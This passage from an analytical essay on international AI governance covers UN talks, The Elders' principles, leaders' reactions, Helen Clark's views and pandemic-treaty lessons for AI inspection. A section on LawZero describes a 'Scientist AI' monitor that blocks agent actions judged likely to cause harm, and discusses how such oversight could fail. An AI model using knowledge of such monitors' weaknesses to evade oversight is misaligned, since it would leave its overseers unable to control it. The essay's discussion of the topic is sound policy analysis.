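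The lawyers thought universal access to AI was the subject most likely to produce commitments. The co-chairs' summary is consistent with this view, as its areas of "emerging convergence" include AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The nuclear bargain also gave states access to technology, but they accepted inspections in return, and the dialogue has produced nothing comparable.

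The second meeting will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the main obstacle is that the presence of every country makes the dialogue legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

### The September 2026 principles and the Vatican declaration

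On 21 September 2026, the day the panel's brief appeared, The Elders (2026) published *The Elders' AI Principles for Leaders*. They accused governments of failing to protect people from the "existential and other threats" of AI. They had not used the word "existential" in their March call. They also wrote that the United States and China "must take the lead" in opening negotiations on international governance, aimed at common AI safety standards.

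This is much closer to how the Non-Proliferation Treaty began than the 2023 proposal was. It reflects the power of two governments to decide whether an agreement succeeds. But it also gives them a great deal of control over the terms, which fits awkwardly with The Elders' wish for a more inclusive system. The Elders didn't name an agency or a treaty, or specify what the standards should contain.

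To ensure accountability, The Elders asked leaders to enforce existing laws, pass new ones where there are gaps, and break up excessive concentrations of power. They also rejected the idea that a country that regulates AI must fall behind. Under their principle of restraint, the use of force must remain a human responsibility, and leaders should reject both weapons that select their own targets and commercial AI systems that influence who is targeted.

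The principle of independence is the most original. They argued that a leader cannot govern an industry while relying on it for advice, infrastructure, campaign support or the promise of jobs, and that a state should not hand its core functions to systems that neither it nor the public can examine. Such dependence is a plausible reason for weak regulation, one that The Elders mostly missed in their earlier texts. Few governments could meet the standard soon, though, because the companies have so much of the expertise and computing power.

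The Elders also wrote that the goal of cooperation is "not to slow progress" but to make AI safe, trustworthy and beneficial. Two months earlier, however, Santos and Mukwege had signed the Nobel laureates' declaration at the Vatican. In the text that The Elders reproduced, the laureates asked governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms, including verification and evaluations from inside and outside the companies. They also called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems.

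The two texts don't strictly contradict each other. The laureates wanted the means to slow down, which governments could build without using, and The Elders described the purpose of cooperation without ruling out every delay. But a politician who read both would reasonably take different advice from each. The Elders may have chosen the milder wording to reassure governments that fear losing a race. If so, that choice fits oddly with their advice that leaders listen to the AI companies asking for stronger governance, because several American industry leaders had just called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

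### Would governments agree?

President Trump responded for the United States the next day, 22 September, in his speech to the General Assembly. He rejected any international control of AI, calling it a "globalist scheme". *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared people who warn about AI with those who had warned about climate change. Trump promised that his government would watch the technology closely, but would encourage it rather than restrain it.

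Guterres had asked the same meeting for a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight. He also wanted the leading countries to share information about new safety risks. He went further than The Elders on speed by calling for conditions that would allow the "responsible pacing" of AI. His framework would demand less of governments than a treaty and an inspectorate, but it would still need information from American companies, and independent oversight is close to what Trump had in mind when he refused.

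Other leaders were more open to rules but had different priorities. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted countries to be able to audit AI models themselves and confirmed that France would compete in the race to build them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more concerned that the benefits would be unevenly spread.

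The best evidence that leaders are still considering an international agency is a statement that Finland and Norway organised, made by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed agreed thresholds of capability. This is more precise than anything The Elders have written about the agency's work, and a capability threshold is a better trigger than a number of chips. *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada* (EFE, 2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the initiative.

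The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among those who signed, but no American or Chinese leader did. France, Britain, India and New Zealand were also missing from the published list, though it remains open to new signatures. In agreeing to "explore", the signatories did not commit to building anything.

These governments could start without the United States by agreeing on common tests, reporting serious incidents to one another and asking the General Assembly to begin work on a treaty. But they couldn't send an inspector into an American or Chinese laboratory against its government's wishes. Without that access, an agency could set standards for other states but not for the ones that matter most.

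A direct agreement between the United States and China may be slightly more likely than a UN agency. Trump had attacked a global scheme, which does not necessarily rule out a deal with Beijing, and he was due to meet Xi Jinping in New York days later. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of the leading American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight he had rejected. Their support weakens the argument that rules would cripple American industry, but only governments can sign a treaty.

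## Clark's own arguments on pandemics, trustworthy AI and democracy

Clark has signed many statements about AI but said little about it in her own name. The diary on her website has 28 entries under pandemic preparedness and no category for AI. In *The Doomsday Clock is moving again*, her February 2025 newsletter for The Elders, she listed "unregulated AI" as an existential threat, along with the climate and nature crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. She supported the climate warning by noting that January was 1.75°C warmer than before industrialisation, but she didn't explain how AI could endanger everyone.

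Clark went slightly further in remarks she sent to the Tokyo Conference, which opened on 3 March 2025, according to The Genron NPO's *António Guterres and other world leaders discuss restoration of peace* (2025). In *Cooperation isn't utopian*, she said AI was developing at a "dizzying pace" and the world was "nowhere near any effective form of global regulation". She wanted regulation to protect human rights, dignity and privacy. She was speaking for The Elders, so this was also the group's position.

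Those three concerns don't explain why she calls AI an existential threat. A law that protected privacy and let people appeal against automated decisions would do a lot of good, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using a model to design a pathogen. The biological risks she has worked on with the Nuclear Threat Initiative would justify that description much better, but she didn't mention them in either text.

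Clark's main argument in Tokyo was that no country can manage AI, pandemics, climate change or nuclear weapons alone, and that cooperation has worked before. She cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty behind the recovery of the ozone layer, which Max Tegmark also uses as a precedent. To make it work, governments restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and later set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. A few companies made most of the chemicals, much as a few companies build the leading AI models, but the chemical makers could sell substitutes, and nobody has a harmless substitute for advanced AI.

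Her other precedent is less familiar and perhaps more useful. She noted that the UN expanded the Security Council in the 1960s although most of its permanent members initially didn't want it. Only one of the five voted for the change in 1963, yet all five had ratified it by 1965. A large majority of states can evidently persuade reluctant powers to accept a change. But the five kept their vetoes, so they gave up far less than the United States or China would by letting inspectors into its AI companies.

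### The conversation with LawZero

Clark's *ProHuman* episode with Sam Ramadori of LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit, came out on 29 July 2026 under the title "A Better Path". In notes published with it, the partners of The Elders wrote that the cooperation the two discussed would protect countries' sovereignty as well as their people. They also warned that treating AI as a race between the United States and China puts humanity at risk. In this introduction, the producers don't attribute the warning or any other argument to Clark, so the episode is better evidence of whom she associates with on AI than of her opinions.

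Ramadori came to LawZero from BrainBox AI, a company that uses AI to manage buildings, according to The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. Yoshua Bengio leads LawZero's research. LawZero considers the present way of building advanced AI "dangerously flawed", because the systems are opaque and companies train them in ways that produce behaviour they can't reliably control.

Its researchers propose an alternative they call Scientist AI. Most companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. A Scientist AI would try to understand the world without preferring any particular outcome. When asked about a statement, it would give the probability that the statement is true. The World Economic Forum's *LawZero* lists scientific discovery and the oversight of AI agents among the intended uses. To oversee an agent, the system would estimate the chance that the agent's next action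 would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the chance was too high.

This is a sensible idea with some obvious difficulties. The overseer has to predict the effects of an action at least as well as the agent does, which gets harder as agents improve. Anyone could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which step would best achieve a goal and then taking that step. And customers mostly want AI that does the work, so companies have little commercial reason to sell AI that only gives estimates.

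Several governments could change those incentives by jointly paying for the computing power a safer system needs, agreeing on common tests, and refusing to buy AI that fails them. This would appeal to countries that have no leading AI company and don't want to depend entirely on American or Chinese ones. Britain has started on a modest version. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain will work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and that others wanted to learn from its AI Security Institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Sharing such results helps governments defend themselves, but gives them no authority over the company that built the model.

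### What became of the pandemic recommendations

Clark's arguments about pandemics are much more developed. In Tokyo she said the world was repeating "a panic and neglect cycle", in which money and attention increase during an outbreak but drop when it ends, and governments fail to make the reforms they need.

Her Independent Panel tried to break this cycle in 2021. Its main recommendations included:

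- **Early warning.** The World Health Organization (WHO) should be able to publish information about a suspected outbreak immediately, without the approval of the government concerned.
- **Investigation.** WHO experts should have access to outbreak sites at short notice, with standing visas so that no government could delay them at the border.
- **Finance.** A new facility should spend $5–10 billion a year on preparedness and be able to release $50–100 billion quickly in a crisis.
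- **Leadership.** A council led by heads of state and government should keep pandemics on the political agenda and hold countries to account.

The panel also wanted a treaty within six months.

Governments adopted the parts that demanded least of them. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on outbreaks, to add a new highest level of alert. But the WHO must still normally ask a government to verify a report, and it has no right to send investigators in. The World Bank has hosted a Pandemic Fund since 2022, though the UN's latest declaration on pandemics acknowledged an annual gap of about $15 billion in preparedness funding. Governments didn't adopt the proposed leaders' council.

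The WHO's member states took four years to reach the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on 20 May 2025. The WHO calls it legally binding, but it isn't in force. The member states left the hardest part, how to share dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, for an annex. Cullinan (2026) writes in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that they can't implement the agreement without the annex.

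Countries where a new disease appears hold the samples, while companies elsewhere make most of the vaccines. African governments insist that access to samples and a share of the benefits carry equal weight. Under their proposal, the material and data would stay with countries or regions, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Pakistan's delegate answered the objection that companies can get genetic sequences anyway by saying that countries will share quickly only when they "can see what comes back".

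After two weeks of talks in November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, a year later than the original. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

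Governments also had difficulty agreeing on the UN declaration, which Clark said could "help the world move forward", and failed to reach consensus at a special meeting on 25 September 2026. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that the United States, which has left the WHO, objected to the declaration's mention of the pathogen-sharing arrangement, while the European Union wanted more accountability for the money. The General Assembly passed the declaration in October by 153 votes to three. In allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026), a statement from a coalition that The Elders helped convene, Clark said that action was "still too slow and not concrete or ambitious enough". She asked governments to settle the annex by May and to start on the rest of the agreement in the meantime.

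### Inspecting an outbreak and inspecting an AI company

There is no record that Clark has applied these lessons to AI. In her newsletter and her Tokyo speech, she only listed the two threats together. Another Elder has made the comparison. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Clark may well agree, but the more detailed comparison below is not hers.

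The panel's proposal on investigation looks the most transferable to AI. A government that finds a new disease has reasons to keep quiet, because other countries may close their borders to its people and goods. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in 2021, other countries imposed travel bans on it. An AI company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model also has reasons to keep quiet, since it could lose customers or face a lawsuit. In both cases outsiders bear much of the risk, and disclosure hurts the people who have the information. An international inspector with the right to enter, examine the evidence and publish a warning would address this problem in both.

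In one way AI should be easier, because a company is subject to the law of the country where it operates, so that country's government can order it to admit inspectors without any treaty. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that governments have largely not created systems for reviewing the safety of AI as they have for medicines and cars.

The comparison starts to fail when inspectors have to decide where to go. A government can't fully hide an outbreak, because patients travel. Doctors in Thailand identified a case of Covid-19 in January 2020, before China had confirmed that the virus spread between people. But a model that a company uses only internally may leave no trace outside the company. AI inspectors therefore couldn't wait for signs of a problem, as disease investigators can, and would need regular access to companies that appeared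 to have done nothing wrong.

The comparison with pandemics also fails on what inspectors can establish and share. Laboratories around the world can sequence a virus and compare results, and publishing the sequence lets companies begin work on a vaccine. There is no equally settled test for a dangerous AI model, and publishing the model so that others could study it would also make it available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. An AI inspectorate would need strict secrecy about its evidence and a duty to publish its conclusions, so other governments would have to accept much of what it reported without seeing the evidence.

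The biggest difference is bargaining power. Countries that hold virus samples can demand vaccines in exchange. With AI, the United States and China have the leading companies and receive most of the profits, so other countries have nothing similar to withhold. Their best leverage is probably access to their markets. They could allow only inspected models to be sold there, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. That would be a significant cost to the companies, but it wouldn't affect models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

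Governments refused the WHO a right of entry even after a pandemic that killed millions of people, which suggests they may not accept one for AI either. The history of the annex suggests that timing also matters. ABC News listed AI among the worries that have drawn world leaders' attention away from pandemics. If Clark's cycle also applies to AI, governments should negotiate inspection while leaders are still alarmed. A treaty that created an agency but left its powers for later could easily stall, as the Pandemic Agreement has.

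### Disinformation and democracy

Clark has said even less about AI's effects on democracy. Her most pointed comments on technology came weeks after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019, which the gunman streamed live on Facebook. In City AM's *Anti-social media*, she described social media as "gangland, no rules" and said that regulators were always trying to catch up. She mentioned AI as a tool that should have recognised the video but didn't. She was unimpressed by the companies' explanation that they had too little footage to train it on, since violent films offer plenty. Asked about extreme wealth in Liu's (2025) *Exclusive Interview*, she said that it distorts political influence and undermines trust in democratic institutions, but she did not mention AI. The March 2026 call she signed does make the link to AI, but she has not developed the point in her own published remarks.
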